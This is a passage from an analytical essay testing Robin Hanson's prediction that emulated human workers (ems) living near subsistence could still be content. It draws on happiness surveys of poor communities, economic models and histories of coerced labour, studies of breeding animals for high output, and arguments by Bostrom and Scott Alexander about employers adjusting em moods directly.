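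The averages ranged from 5.1 to 8.6. The table shows six of the sites, with the value of the bought goods (such as cooking pots, phones and motorbikes) that people owned.

| Site | Bought goods per person | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Western highlands, Guatemala | $560 | 8.6 |
| Juruá River, Brazil | $232 | 8.4 |
| Tsimane' territory, Bolivia | $141 | 6.3 |
| Turkana, Kenya | $43 | 5.8 |
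| Ordos Desert, China | $4,376 | 5.3 |
| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | $4 | 5.1 |

Across the 19 sites, satisfaction still rose with income, by about 0.9 points for each tenfold increase, not much less than the 1.2 points in Gallup's national data. But at an income of $200 a year, the trend line through these communities gives a rating of about 6.8, much higher than the rating of about 3.0 from the line through Gallup's countries.

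Some of that gap is due to measurement. The difference between the two questions could account for a point, or more in poor countries. The incomes aren't comparable either, because Galbraith and colleagues estimated them from the goods people bought and left out the crops, fish and game they provided for themselves. In a separate study of 33 similar communities, which Galbraith and colleagues cite, counting such things raised the average income from $505 to $1,852 per adult. On Gallup's trend line, a difference that large corresponds to about 0.7 points. Together, the two adjustments would explain about 1.7 points of the 3.8-point gap, so much of it remains.

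The adjustment for income also shows that many of these people were not at subsistence in Hanson's sense. A family with no cash but a river full of fish can eat for free, whereas an em would have to pay for every second of its existence.

People's villages predicted their satisfaction better than their household wealth did. Wealth alone explained only 5% of the differences in satisfaction between individuals, but a model that also included their village explained 35%. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that social support, trust and contact with nature might be responsible, though their survey could not test this. They left out villages with 20 households or fewer and villages in unusual circumstances, such as those with large aid projects, so their results describe poor people who live in functioning communities.

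### What makes poor people's ratings rise and fall

People's reasons for their ratings help show what goes wrong in subsistence life. In *Happy just because*, Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues (2021) interviewed 474 adults up to four times over a year among the Tsimane' in Bolivia, the Baka in Cameroon and the Punan in Indonesian Borneo, who live largely by farming, hunting and gathering. People rated their lives from 0 ("very bad") to 4 ("very good") and then explained their answer. Rescaled to 0–10, the averages were 6.8 for the Baka, 6.3 for the Tsimane' and 5.8 for the Punan.

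People who rated their lives highly often couldn't say why, and some laughed at the question, but those who gave low ratings nearly always had a reason. Reyes-García and colleagues think moderate happiness may be the normal human state, which people feel no need to explain. If they are right, emulated workers might be moderately happy as long as nothing much was wrong.

Health was the most common specific reason in all three groups. It made up 63% of the Punan's explanations and about 40% of the Tsimane's. Among the Punan, it usually accompanied a low rating. This included people's own illnesses and the illness or death of relatives. Ems would be free of most of these troubles, which is probably the best support for Hanson in any of these surveys.

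The Baka's ratings also changed with the seasons. They averaged 2.9 out of 4 (about 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 10) when families went to forest camps to hunt and collect honey, and 2.06 (about 5.2) during field clearing, when work is heaviest and food is scarce. An em would work hard all year but never go hungry, and these data can't separate the effect of heavy work from that of scarce food. Different numbers of people also answered in each season, so some of the change may reflect who was available.

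One study of a poor society does come close to measuring mood. For *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020), Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues visited the Hadza, a group of about 1,200 people in northern Tanzania, many of whom still live by hunting and gathering. In the first of two surveys, they asked people whether they had been sad, happy or a mixture of both during the previous week. On a scale from 1 (sad) to 3 (happy), the Hadza averaged 2.91 and a comparison group of Poles averaged 2.18, which means at least 91% of the Hadza surveyed said they had been happy.

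The second survey used four standard questions about how happy people consider themselves, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The Hadza averaged 5.83, about 1.3 points above the Poles, but the gap may be large partly because the Polish average was low. Frackowiak and colleagues list earlier averages of 5.62 for an American sample and 5.68 for a Mexican one, only slightly below the Hadza's.

These results call for some caution because one of the four questions related differently to the others in the two groups, and the Hadza answered aloud to visiting researchers. Both visits were between June and August, so if the Hadza have a bad season like the Baka's at another time of year, the surveys would have missed it.

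### Satisfied but worried in Calcutta

Life in a forest camp may be a poor guide to the life of an em, which would live in a crowded city and compete for every job. For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people closer to that situation: slum residents, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta (now Kolkata). Their overall life satisfaction was slightly below neutral, but on average they were satisfied with particular parts of their lives.

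The blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012) quotes some of the figures. On a scale from 1 to 3, overall satisfaction averaged 1.93, compared with 2.43 for students at Calcutta University. Satisfaction with family averaged 2.50 and satisfaction with income 2.12. So they were less satisfied than the students, but mostly not deeply dissatisfied.

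In a later study, *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, Biswas-Diener and Diener (2006) compared 67 people living on Calcutta's pavements and railway platforms with 78 homeless people they interviewed in Fresno, California, and 41 at Dignity Village, a self-governing tent camp in Portland, Oregon. They asked people how satisfied they were with life and how often they had felt various emotions in the past month. In the table, pleasant feelings are the average of joy and affection, and unpleasant feelings are the average of anger, sadness, guilt and worry.

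| | Calcutta | Dignity Village | Fresno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $24 | $270 | $358 |
| Life satisfaction (5 to 35, 20 is neutral) | 22.2 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Pleasant feelings (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unpleasant feelings (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The people living on the pavements of Calcutta were the most satisfied with their lives, yet they were the only group with more unpleasant feelings than pleasant ones. Biswas-Diener and Diener point out that most people elsewhere report far more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones. The differences in emotion between the three groups were only marginally significant, so people in Calcutta may not really feel worse than those in Fresno. Even so, the Calcutta group judged their lives positively overall while reporting frequent sadness and worry over a month.

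That weakens Hanson's argument more than the low Gallup ratings do. People can judge their lives worth living without having "plenty of joy", and for motivating people, feelings matter more than that judgement. The Hadza results point the other way, so poverty doesn't have to feel like this.

Biswas-Diener and Diener attribute the high life satisfaction in Calcutta mainly to social ties. Many homeless people there live with their families, whereas homeless Americans often had no contact with theirs. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in Calcutta rated their satisfaction with family at 5.93, compared with about 4.3 in both American groups. Those in Calcutta who shared their stretch of pavement with more people also tended to be more satisfied with life (a correlation of 0.37).

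Their figures show that people in Calcutta felt less affection than the American groups (3.65 out of 7, compared with 4.62 and 4.68), although they write the opposite. Family may have made life on the pavement feel worthwhile without making it feel warm from day to day. In *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, an article for a general audience, Biswas-Diener says the research doesn't quite support either romantic ideas about the "noble poor" or the idea that money alone brings happiness.

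The Americans were less satisfied, even though they had better access to food, shelter and medical care, and more than ten times the income. A lack of company may not be the only reason. Poverty in Fresno also carries a stigma that it may not carry in Calcutta, where so many others are poor, and most of the people interviewed in Fresno had suffered abuse and used drugs. Ems would resemble the people of Calcutta in living among others who are also poor, but it is less certain that they would have company.

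### Before there were surveys

Hanson's comparison is partly with the past, since he holds that most humans lived near subsistence until the industrial era. We have no surveys of how medieval peasants rated their lives. Frackowiak and colleagues hoped that the Hadza could help show whether industrial life has made people happier than their ancestors, but today's Hadza are an uncertain stand-in for those ancestors. They have been in contact with farmers and herders for at least decades, and perhaps centuries, and few societies like theirs survive.

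Diaries and letters offer more direct evidence, but mostly about people who could write. A country parson might keep a diary for forty years while the only record of his labourers was in the burial register. People also tend to write when something has happened, so they may seldom record ordinary contentment. The Tsimane' and Baka similarly struggled to find anything to say about a life that was going well.

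*Historical Analysis of National Subjective Wellbeing Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Hills, Proto and colleagues, 2019) used the pleasantness of words in published books to estimate wellbeing, because diaries are scarce. Its index begins in 1820, when industry was already changing Britain, so it covers little of the period Hanson has in mind. The index also depends on what authors chose to write and what publishers thought would sell.

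Health records go back much further and include the poor. Skeletons show how tall people grew and whether hunger or disease interrupted their growth as children, and parish registers show when people died. In many pre-industrial populations, between a third and a half of children died before they grew up. These records can't show how parents felt in the years after a child's death. But illness and death are the troubles people in poor communities mention most often today, so it is reasonable to suppose that they caused a large share of past unhappiness too.

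Historians also disagree about how close to subsistence past societies were. Thomas Malthus argued that societies stay close to it because, when people have more than they need, the population grows until incomes fall again. Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), concluded that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) gives a less bleak picture of England, estimating income per person in 1400 at roughly $1,000 a year in 1990 prices. Economic historians usually put bare survival at about $400.

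Malthus's argument doesn't require people to live on the edge of starvation. The population stops growing when deaths match births, and this can happen at a comfortable income if disease kills many people or if couples marry late. By 1400, plague had killed a large part of England's population, leaving the survivors with more land and higher wages.

Ems would have nothing like this to protect their wages, because employers could make more copies whenever pay rose much above running costs. If ems earned 10% more than their running costs, as Hanson apparently guessed, they would have much less to spare than the average English person of 1400, whose income was about 150% above bare survival. But bare survival would be much better for an em, because it would include a healthy mind and pleasant surroundings.

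### Human poverty and em poverty compared

The two kinds of poverty differ in so many ways that it helps to take them one at a time.

| | Poor human communities | Ems | Who is better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Often scarce for part of the year | No hunger | Ems |
| Illness and pain | The most common specific complaint | None | Ems |
| Deaths of children | Common in the past and in the poorest places now | Few would have children to lose | Ems, but they also miss the pleasure of having children |
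| Surroundings | Often cramped, damp or dirty | Beautiful and cheap | Ems, at least until they get used to it |
| Comparison with others | Neighbours are mostly poor too | Other ems are mostly poor too | About equal |
| Free goods | Game, fish, firewood, wild food | None that sustain life | Humans |
| Free time | Varies with the season | About 12 hours a day including sleep; none for most spurs | Usually humans |
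| Festivals | Shared by the whole community | Possible, but each day off costs money | Humans |
| Control over work | Many work their own fields or hunt when they choose | Employers set the tasks | Humans |
| Family and friends | Usually close by | Depends on how employers copy them | Uncertain |

Ems do better on nearly all the physical items, which are the ones people in poor communities complain about most. This is a serious point in Hanson's favour. If the Punan were never ill and never lost a child, they would presumably give far fewer low ratings.

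The human advantages mostly concern time and other people. An em could buy some time off, depending on how far its earnings exceed its running costs. Suppose it costs 100 a day to run and earns 110 for each day it works, a margin of 10%. Running for a year costs 36,500, which takes about 332 days to earn, so it can take about 33 days off. With a margin of 1% it could take fewer than four days off, and with 50% about 122.

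A festival also requires people to be free on the same day. In a village, everyone stops work when the harvest is in. Ems in one office might run at different speeds for different employers, so one em's evening could end before a friend finished a sentence. To celebrate together, they would have to pay to run at the same speed, or live mainly among ems who already did.

Company at work may be easier to provide. Mappiness users were about as happy when they chatted while working as when they weren't working, and a colleague who has a job to do anyway adds nothing to the running cost. An employer could also copy a whole team of friends instead of just one of them, and would have a reason to if the friends worked better together or if ems would only agree to be copied with their friends.

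A single copy would be much worse off. When an employer copies one worker from a close family or a good team, the copy remembers everyone but may have no claim on their time, since the original is still with them. The homeless people in Calcutta had very little, but most of them had not lost the people they loved in this way. The separation might hardly matter to a spur that lives an hour, but for a copy that works for years, it could be the largest difference between its poverty and that of the homeless in Calcutta.

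## Can workers be highly productive and still suffer?

Most people in those poor communities worked for themselves or their families. An em would work for an employer, who might get more work out of it by making it miserable. Slave owners and livestock breeders raised output in ways that caused great suffering, so their record helps show when high output and suffering go together.

### Threats, rewards and the kind of work

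An employer can motivate workers with rewards or threats. Stefano Fenoaltea (1984) argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* that the better choice depends on whether the work needs mainly effort or mainly care.

Fear can make people work fast, at least while someone is watching. It suits jobs like digging ore, because an overseer can easily see who has fallen behind, and a frightened digger can move as much rock as a cheerful one. It works badly for delicate jobs, because frightened people make mistakes and people who hate their boss may make them deliberately, though a little anxiety may help an auditor spot errors. Someone who resents pruning vines can ruin plants that took years to grow, and nobody may notice until the harvest. Fenoaltea used this distinction between jobs to explain how owners managed slaves in different industries and why they freed some more readily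 than others.

Gang labour on American plantations was work of the first kind. According to the National Humanities Center, a research institute, planters divided cultivation into simple tasks that were easy to supervise closely. Field hands worked in lock-step while an overseer or driver with a whip watched them.

But employers don't always use rewards to motivate careful work. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*, a theoretical paper, distinguishes "star" roles, where the employer mostly learns of successes, from "guardian" roles, where the employer mostly learns of failures. In the model, large rewards work best for stars and severe punishments work best for guardians. A power station operator, for example, must be very careful, but nobody hears about the nights when nothing goes wrong. The punishment in such a job could be dismissal rather than pain.

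### Why threats fall on people with few alternatives

Chwe's *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (1990) models an employer who can hurt a worker as well as pay her. In the model, threatening pain can be rational, and employers inflict it on people whose alternatives are bad.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. A job succeeds 80% of the time if a worker tries hard and 40% if she slacks. The employer sees only whether it succeeded. She dislikes trying hard as much as losing 10 in pay. Since effort raises her chance of success by 40 percentage points, she will slack unless success leaves her at least 10 / 0.4 = 25 better off than failure.

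She also has to expect at least as much from this job, after allowing for the effort, as she could get elsewhere. The table shows a contract that meets both conditions at the lowest cost to the employer. "Pain worth 10" means pain that is as bad for her as losing 10 in pay.

| What she could get elsewhere | After success | After failure | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Paid 45 | Paid 20 | 40 |
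| 10 | Paid 25 | Paid nothing | 20 |
| 0 | Paid 15 | Pain worth 10 | 12 |

In the last row, the threat of pain saves the employer 8 per job, because without it he would have to pay 25 for each success, or 20 per job on average. The worker is worse off by 10. She loses 8 in pay and 2 in pain, since one job in five fails even though she always tries hard. In the first row, the threat would gain the employer nothing, because the worker would leave unless he paid her extra to accept it. Chwe's model could also explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults.

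Chwe takes the worker's alternatives as given. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can make them worse, for example by hiring guards, confiscating identity documents or influencing the courts. Suppose the employer in the last row hires guards, which lowers the value of leaving from 0 to −15 for the worker. He can now pay her nothing and threaten pain worth 25 if she fails. This saves him another 12 per job, so he gains if the guards cost less than that.

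Guards are most useful to the employer when the worker succeeds often, because he would otherwise have to pay her for each success. If she tries hard and succeeds 80% of the time, each point by which guards worsen her alternatives saves him 0.8 points on average. If she succeeded half as often, it would save him only 0.4. Coercion and effort therefore rise together in the model, and workers with worse alternatives work harder and face more coercion. More productive employers also use more coercion, so a worker is worse off with them, whereas economists usually expect the opposite in free labour markets.

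These results depend partly on the model treating work as a single quantity of effort and leaving out any clumsiness caused by fear. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do find that coercion harms productivity in one way, by discouraging workers from learning skills that are useful only to their current employer, since becoming more productive there would bring them more coercion. They suggest this could help explain why coercion is less common in skilled and careful work.

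### How productive was American slavery?

The best-known attempt to measure the output of coerced workers is *Time on the Cross* (1974), by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. They divided the value of farm output by a combined measure of land, labour and capital. By this ratio, slave farms around 1860 were 28% more efficient than free Southern farms and 40% more efficient than free Northern farms.

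Paul David and Peter Temin objected that this compared the value of crops, not how well people worked. Only southern farms could grow cotton, which sold for high prices. Gavin Wright added that the figures came from an exceptional cotton harvest at a time of strong demand. In *Without Consent or Contract* (1989), Fogel attributed the advantage to gang labour on the larger plantations. He estimated that slaves there produced as much in about 35 minutes as free farmers did in an hour.

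In *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that the labour supplied by the black population fell by 28 to 37% per head after emancipation ended the coercion, partly because women and children spent less time in the fields. Freed families also left the gangs and farmed separate plots when they could. Fogel and Engerman found the disappearance of gang labour puzzling, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky think it is easy to explain if force had kept people in the gangs.

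Historians still disagree about whether slaves produced more per hour or mainly worked more hours. Either way, owners got more work from slaves than the slaves would have given freely. After emancipation, many gave up income to escape that work, which is also evidence of how bad it had been.

The rise in cotton picking rates is weaker evidence that pain raised output. The amount a slave picked in a day increased about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. Edward Baptist, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), attributed the increase largely to torture, as overseers whipped people who missed rising quotas. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode had already credited new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. If they are right, whipping may have been constant and still caused little of the increase.

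The number of punishments per worker can also understate the fear they cause. From a Louisiana planter's diary, Fogel and Engerman calculated that field hands received an average of 0.7 whippings a year. Herbert Gutman pointed out that, in the same diary, there was a whipping on the plantation every four or five days. A worker might go a year without being whipped and still see or hear about dozens of whippings.

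### Would employers punish ems?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects competition to bring more punishment at work but little profit from slavery, since wages would already be so low. If an em costs 100 a day to run and earns 110, an owner who pays it no wages must still cover the 100, and so gains only 10. The owner also has to stop it from escaping.

Even a small saving may be enough to sustain slavery. Fogel and Engerman estimated that over a lifetime, a typical field hand received about 90% of the income he produced, mostly as food, clothing and shelter. Critics thought the share was much lower. But if Fogel and Engerman were right, American slavery survived on a margin about as small as the one in this example.

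Owners would gain far more if Caplan is right that fear can make workers more productive. If fear raised the em's daily output by 20%, from 110 to 132, the owner would gain 22 on top of the 10 saved in wages. Rivals who treated their ems well would then struggle to match the owner's prices.

Low wages might give employers more reason to punish ems. The worker in the earlier example tries hard only if success leaves her 25 better off than failure. An em that earns 10 more than its running costs can lose only 10 in pay and still afford to keep running. The other 15 would have to come from something else, such as pain, the threat of deletion or pride in the work. Hanson expects performance pay to be more common in the em economy, but it would be hard to arrange for workers with so little pay to lose. An employer could avoid the problem by copying someone who would try hard anyway, or by paying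 bonuses to the em's clan.

Whether an em suffers would depend largely on its alternatives to working for its employer. Running costs fall roughly in line with speed, so an em that costs 100 a day at full speed could retire at a thousandth of that speed for about 0.1 a day. An em with modest savings and the right to retire could leave a cruel employer, and Chwe's model suggests that its employer would have little to gain from hurting it. A stolen copy would lack this protection. Hanson says most ems would fear theft of their minds because it could lead to torture and slavery.

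Clans could also protect their members. Hanson expects each clan to negotiate over work as a unit, so an employer who hurt one copy might lose access to a million others. That is a much stronger threat than one worker's resignation, and it may be the best reason to expect employers to treat ems decently if they are not slaves.

Whether suffering workers can be productive also depends on the kind of work. Hanson expects some ems to be managers and programmers, and spurs to do counselling, auditing and law enforcement. Most of this work needs care or initiative. A terrified counsellor would be little use, though an auditor is close to a guardian and might work under threat of punishment for anything she missed. Fear works best for the most repetitive tasks, and ordinary software would probably take over many of those.

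Spurs could push some work back towards the plantation model. An employer who divides a project into hour-long tasks and measures each one makes the work easier to supervise, as the planters did. Suppose a hundred equally able copies of one clerk each check the same number of forms. If 99 finish in an hour and one takes 70 minutes, the employer will suspect that the slow one didn't try. Employers could also tell from such comparisons when a task was simply hard, so they would punish fewer ems for bad luck. But even if employers never had to carry out the threat of punishment, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model when they can observe effort perfectly, workers could still be afraid of it all day.

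Employers would have more reason to treat trainees well than the spurs copied from them. If a trainee learns less than she could because she expects skill to bring her harsher treatment, every copy made from her will be less skilled. Once she has learned the job, her copies have the skill whether or not they want it, so an employer could threaten them without losing that skill. But this would work only if the trainee didn't know how her copies would be treated, or couldn't refuse.

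### What breeding for output did to farm animals

Livestock breeding is the nearest existing case to employers choosing whom to copy, because a breeder can raise output without threatening any animal, by choosing which ones to breed from. In *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) reviewed more than 100 references on pigs, dairy cows, and chickens and turkeys raised for meat. They concluded that animals selected for high production seem to be at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immune problems.

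The evidence is clearest for meat chickens, which gained about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 grams in 1996. One study compared a commercial strain from 1991 with a line from 1957. By six weeks, 9.7% of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the older line. A leg bone disorder affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the older line. The two lines came from different populations, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but other experiments also found more disease and heart trouble in fast-growing birds.

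Selection changed the birds' appetites too. Researchers could force-feed day-old chicks from a lightweight line to 150% above what they chose to eat, but chicks from a heavyweight line were already eating as much as they could hold. Farmers who keep such heavy birds for breeding have to ration their feed to hold down their weight, because heavy hens are less fertile. Nobody intended to breed hungrier chickens, but with greatly increased appetites and limited rations, these birds are presumably hungry for much of their lives.

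The results for pigs and cows are less consistent. In one experiment, 41.5% of boars from a line selected for lean growth had weak rear legs, compared with 28.1% of unselected boars. In a comparison of 20 dairy cows, the high-yielding ones took 217 days to conceive again after calving, and the others took 74. But a 23-year experiment with more cows found no significant difference in three common problems around calving. Rauw and colleagues were also looking for bad side effects, and they accept that selection probably had some good ones. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock* (Van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) likewise reports that selection for output often harms animals, particularly in intensive farming.

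Rauw and colleagues explain the harm with a theory about how animals divide limited resources. Food that an animal uses to grow isn't available for fighting disease or coping with stress. Suppose an animal has 100 units of energy a day and uses 40 to stay alive and 40 to grow, leaving 20 in reserve. If breeding raises the energy used for growth to 55, only 5 remain. The animal may do well in good conditions, but an infection that takes 10 units to fight could now kill it. The theory predicts that selection will first take resources from whatever the breeder isn't measuring. This may be why meat chickens fared worst, since their breeders selected intensively, over many short generations, for almost nothing but weight.

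### Hens chosen by the cage

One experiment with laying hens had the opposite result. Hens in crowded cages often peck their cage-mates, sometimes to death, and farmers usually trim their beaks to limit the damage. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each family of hens together and selected or rejected whole families based on their performance as a group.

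Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone, where no other hen could peck them. Annual output rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen that started the year. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

More than half of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. On average, hens lived for 348 days of the year instead of 169, and their laying rate rose from 0.52 to 0.68 eggs a day. If they had lived longer but laid no faster, they would have produced 0.52 × 348 ≈ 181 eggs each.

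*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison between group-selected hens and a commercial line bred for output in single-bird cages. The commercial hens laid more eggs than the group-selected hens when housed alone, but fewer in 12-bird cages. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in the 12-bird cages had died, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 20% of group-selected hens. The researchers left the hens' beaks intact and the lights bright, so these death rates are higher than a commercial farm would expect.

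According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive. Breeding from the best individual layers can therefore produce an aggressive flock that lays fewer eggs in total. A hen caged alone has no other birds to peck, so selection doesn't remove the tendency. When the breeder judges the whole cage instead, each hen that dies counts against the family that killed her.

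In an experiment with quail, researchers selected two sets of birds for weight by the same method, but housed one set with half-siblings and the other with random companions. Selection clearly increased weight only in the birds housed with half-siblings. Of these birds, 6.6% died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5% of those housed with random companions.

Output and welfare rose together in Muir's cages because harm to the hens, such as early death, reduced the egg output he was selecting for. But a meat chicken with painful legs can still reach its slaughter weight, and a breeder may accept some extra deaths if the survivors grow much faster. Even group selection removes only the suffering that affects the group's results. Muir's hens lived longer, and Muir and colleagues report that they had better feathers and survived heat better, but the hens may still have disliked living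 in a cage.

### How far do bred animals resemble ems?

Hanson expects employers usually to copy whole teams of ems. For mass-market work, he expects teammates to start together, end or retire together, and almost never separate. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists similar conditions for effective group selection: small groups, little movement between them, and the elimination of whole groups. It adds that members should be closely related. Em teams could do without this, because copying a team reproduces every member exactly, whereas breeding mixes the members' genes.

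Selection among teams should therefore work against ems who bully colleagues or take credit for their work, as long as such behavior reduces the team's output. An employer who judged ems individually might choose the bully. Neither method would do much to screen out a programmer who was kind to everyone but privately miserable, if her work was as good as a contented programmer's.

A human employer who drives people too hard may eventually lose them to exhaustion. Spurs, like meat chickens, reach the end of their lives before some of the damage reduces their output. If a miserable way of working makes an em 5% faster for an hour and only slows it down after a month, an employer using hour-long spurs gets the extra speed without the later slowdown.

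Ems also differ from chickens in important ways, several of which favour Hanson. Breeders combined genes over many generations to create chickens unlike any of their ancestors, whereas employers would begin by copying existing people who had coped with life well enough to excel at their jobs. An em also has no heart or legs to fail under the strain. But its time and attention are limited, and repeated training and selection could gradually make it less like the person who was scanned.

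Evidence from humans is also a better guide to the effects of copying workers than of breeding them. Rauw and colleagues explain that the observed correlation between two traits can have the opposite sign to the genetic correlation. For example, high-yielding cows might look healthy because farmers take better care of them, even if the genes for high yield make cows more prone to disease. Copying would avoid this problem because it preserves the whole temperament, while breeding passes on only the genes.

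The other major difference is that a person can set conditions before agreeing to a scan, and an em can complain. Clans could use those complaints to decide which employers to avoid, but only if they heard from the spurs. An employer who deletes each spur at the end of its task could keep the finished work and prevent anyone from asking the spur how the task had felt.

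## What if employers could set mood directly?

An employer might be able to change an em's mood directly, instead of relying on threats and rewards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), two years before Hanson's book. It is a problem for any forecast about ems that is based on human workers, because an employer who could choose an em's mood could override the effects of both its temperament and its working conditions.

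### Bostrom's argument

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* reproduces a section of the book in which Bostrom warns readers not to imagine how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. He thinks it is somewhat more relevant to ask how people feel now. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of how often people have recently had good and bad feelings give an average balance of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1.

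Ems might work much harder than these people, but they would be free of hunger and disease. Bostrom thinks this comparison is mostly beside the point, because mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. "Hedonic state would be a matter of choice", he writes, and in the lightly regulated economy he is considering, the choice would belong to owners seeking the best return on their workers. Whether ems were happy would then depend on which mood was most productive in each job.

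The nurse on the night shift is worried because her ward has too few nurses, and hiring more would cheer her up. If her employer could set the mood of an em copied from her, it could leave the ward understaffed and make the em cheerful, or staff it properly and keep the em anxious. It would choose whichever led to better nursing for the money.

### What a mind tweak might do

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, expects mind tweaks to be much stronger than today's drugs. In his review on Slate Star Codex, he points out that a drug affects the whole body, whereas a tweak could act on one small region of the brain, and an em has no body to suffer side effects. Research would also be easier, because scientists could try a tweak on thousands of copies of one em, compare them with thousands of untreated copies, and reload any copy that was harmed.

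Two tweaks especially worry Alexander. One would imitate a stimulant such as Adderall. An employer could apply it to every worker permanently so that their minds never drifted off the job. The other is wireheading, or directly stimulating the brain's reward centres. Ems who controlled this themselves could feel good whether or not they had any leisure, but Alexander thinks they would be far more abject than slaves if their bosses controlled it. Combined with the stimulant, wireheading could produce workers who never thought, or wanted to think, about anything except their task.

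Many people would refuse such changes, but employers would need only a few who agreed. In a debate on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's page on Bostrom's chapter, one participant argued that when wages are very low, some people facing starvation will let others modify their minds extensively in return for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain. For an em, the equivalent of starvation would be being unable to pay for its hardware.

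### Would the most productive mood be a pleasant one?

If people have been at least moderately happy in most times, places and occupations, a similar level of happiness might be useful for ems too. Bostrom considers this a weak reason for hope, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers may not help a modified em in a virtual office.

He also suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved as a social signal. A cheerful person seems healthy, on good terms with others and confident about the future, which may make her more popular. If a cheerful forager gathered slightly less food than a gloomy one, but her neighbours fed her when she was ill, natural selection could still favour cheerfulness. An employer with detailed records on thousands of copies of a worker would hardly need cheerfulness as a sign that she was in good condition, so the advantage might disappear among ems.

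Comedy improved people's arithmetic in the Warwick experiments, which is some evidence that good moods do more than impress other people. But the experiments lifted mood only briefly, so they can't show whether people are usually more cheerful than their work requires.

Bostrom then asks what would follow if gloomy workers did better. Joyful people may be more prone to creative leaps and flights of fancy, which employers might not want from most of their staff. A sullen or anxious determination to get on with the job without mistakes might be more productive in most lines of work. He imagines someone running up a steep treadmill, in pain, whose next break, more than 49 years away, will also be her death. If the most productive state were like that, he thinks the lives of ems could be far worse than those of poor people in the past.

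His optimistic case is just as extreme. He calls it perfectly possible that "joyful eagerness" is the best state for most jobs, and if so, the em economy could be close to paradise.

Bostrom argues that we don't know the gloomy possibilities are false, and that nobody has yet given a compelling reason to expect ems to be as happy as past workers. He doesn't say that misery is likely. Evidence from human workplaces suggests he is slightly too agnostic, because good moods seem to help with several kinds of work, though not all. But those studies compare moods that people have naturally. An employer using tweaks could try combinations that hardly ever occur in humans, such as intense worry about one page of a contract and complete indifference to everything else, and studies of human workers can't show how productive those would be.

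### How much could employers change?

Hanson first answers that brains are too complicated for anyone to redesign. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing list exchange, Hanson (2016) compares the task to working out how to build a generic financial system from dozens of tangled old financial programs, given the machine code for all of them but none of the readable source code. Someone replied in the same exchange that ems would not be much like today's software, so the analogy may mislead.

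The comparison is a good reason to doubt that anyone could design a new kind of mind from the parts of an old one, but a much weaker reason to doubt that employers could adjust mood. People drank coffee for centuries before anyone knew how it worked. In his own wage forecast, Hanson assumes about 1,000 useful tweaks. If employers could apply any one of them to any of 1,000 scanned people, they would have a million kinds of worker to try. He also thinks a tweak might suppress sexual desire much as castration does. If that is possible, raising or lowering worry doesn't seem much harder.

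The rewards for finding useful tweaks would be large. A commenter on *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the review, considers a tweak that lets an em do the same work with 10% less processing power. If an em cost 100 a day, the tweak would reduce that to 90. The inventors could charge 5 a day for every copy in the industry, and employers would still save 5 on each. A tweak to mood that raised output by a few per cent could be similarly valuable, so researchers would have a strong incentive to look for one.

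Hanson's second answer is that ems would keep most human traits because most are useful. In *The Age of Em*, he expects them to have weaker inclinations towards activities such as art, sex and parenting, but not to lose any major human capacity completely. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life, embody shared standards, or are shared with most mammals. The capacities for pleasure and pain are presumably among these, but how much of each an em would feel is a separate question.

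In his reply to Alexander, Hanson argues that human habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and reusing them makes more sense than throwing them out. Breaks seem to improve even well-motivated people's work, which suggests that tweaking motivation would not remove the need for breaks. A wandering mind can also find problems that nobody was looking for. For example, a lawyer drafting one clause of a contract might drift off and realise that it contradicts another clause ten pages back. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks also tend to lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help with.

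This is a good answer to the idea that the ideal worker is permanently drugged, at least for people with long careers. It applies less well to spurs. A rested spur can finish an hour's work without a break and has little use for office friendships if it will end within a few hours, though it might still need to notice the contradictory clause.

### Why play might survive

Hanson makes a similar case for play in *Play Will Persist*. Some people fear that ems would lose laughter, music, teasing, games and hobbies, because wages would be near subsistence and competition would be fierce. Hanson replies that foragers and farmers played a lot despite living near subsistence, and that many animals play too, including birds, turtles, fish and some invertebrates.

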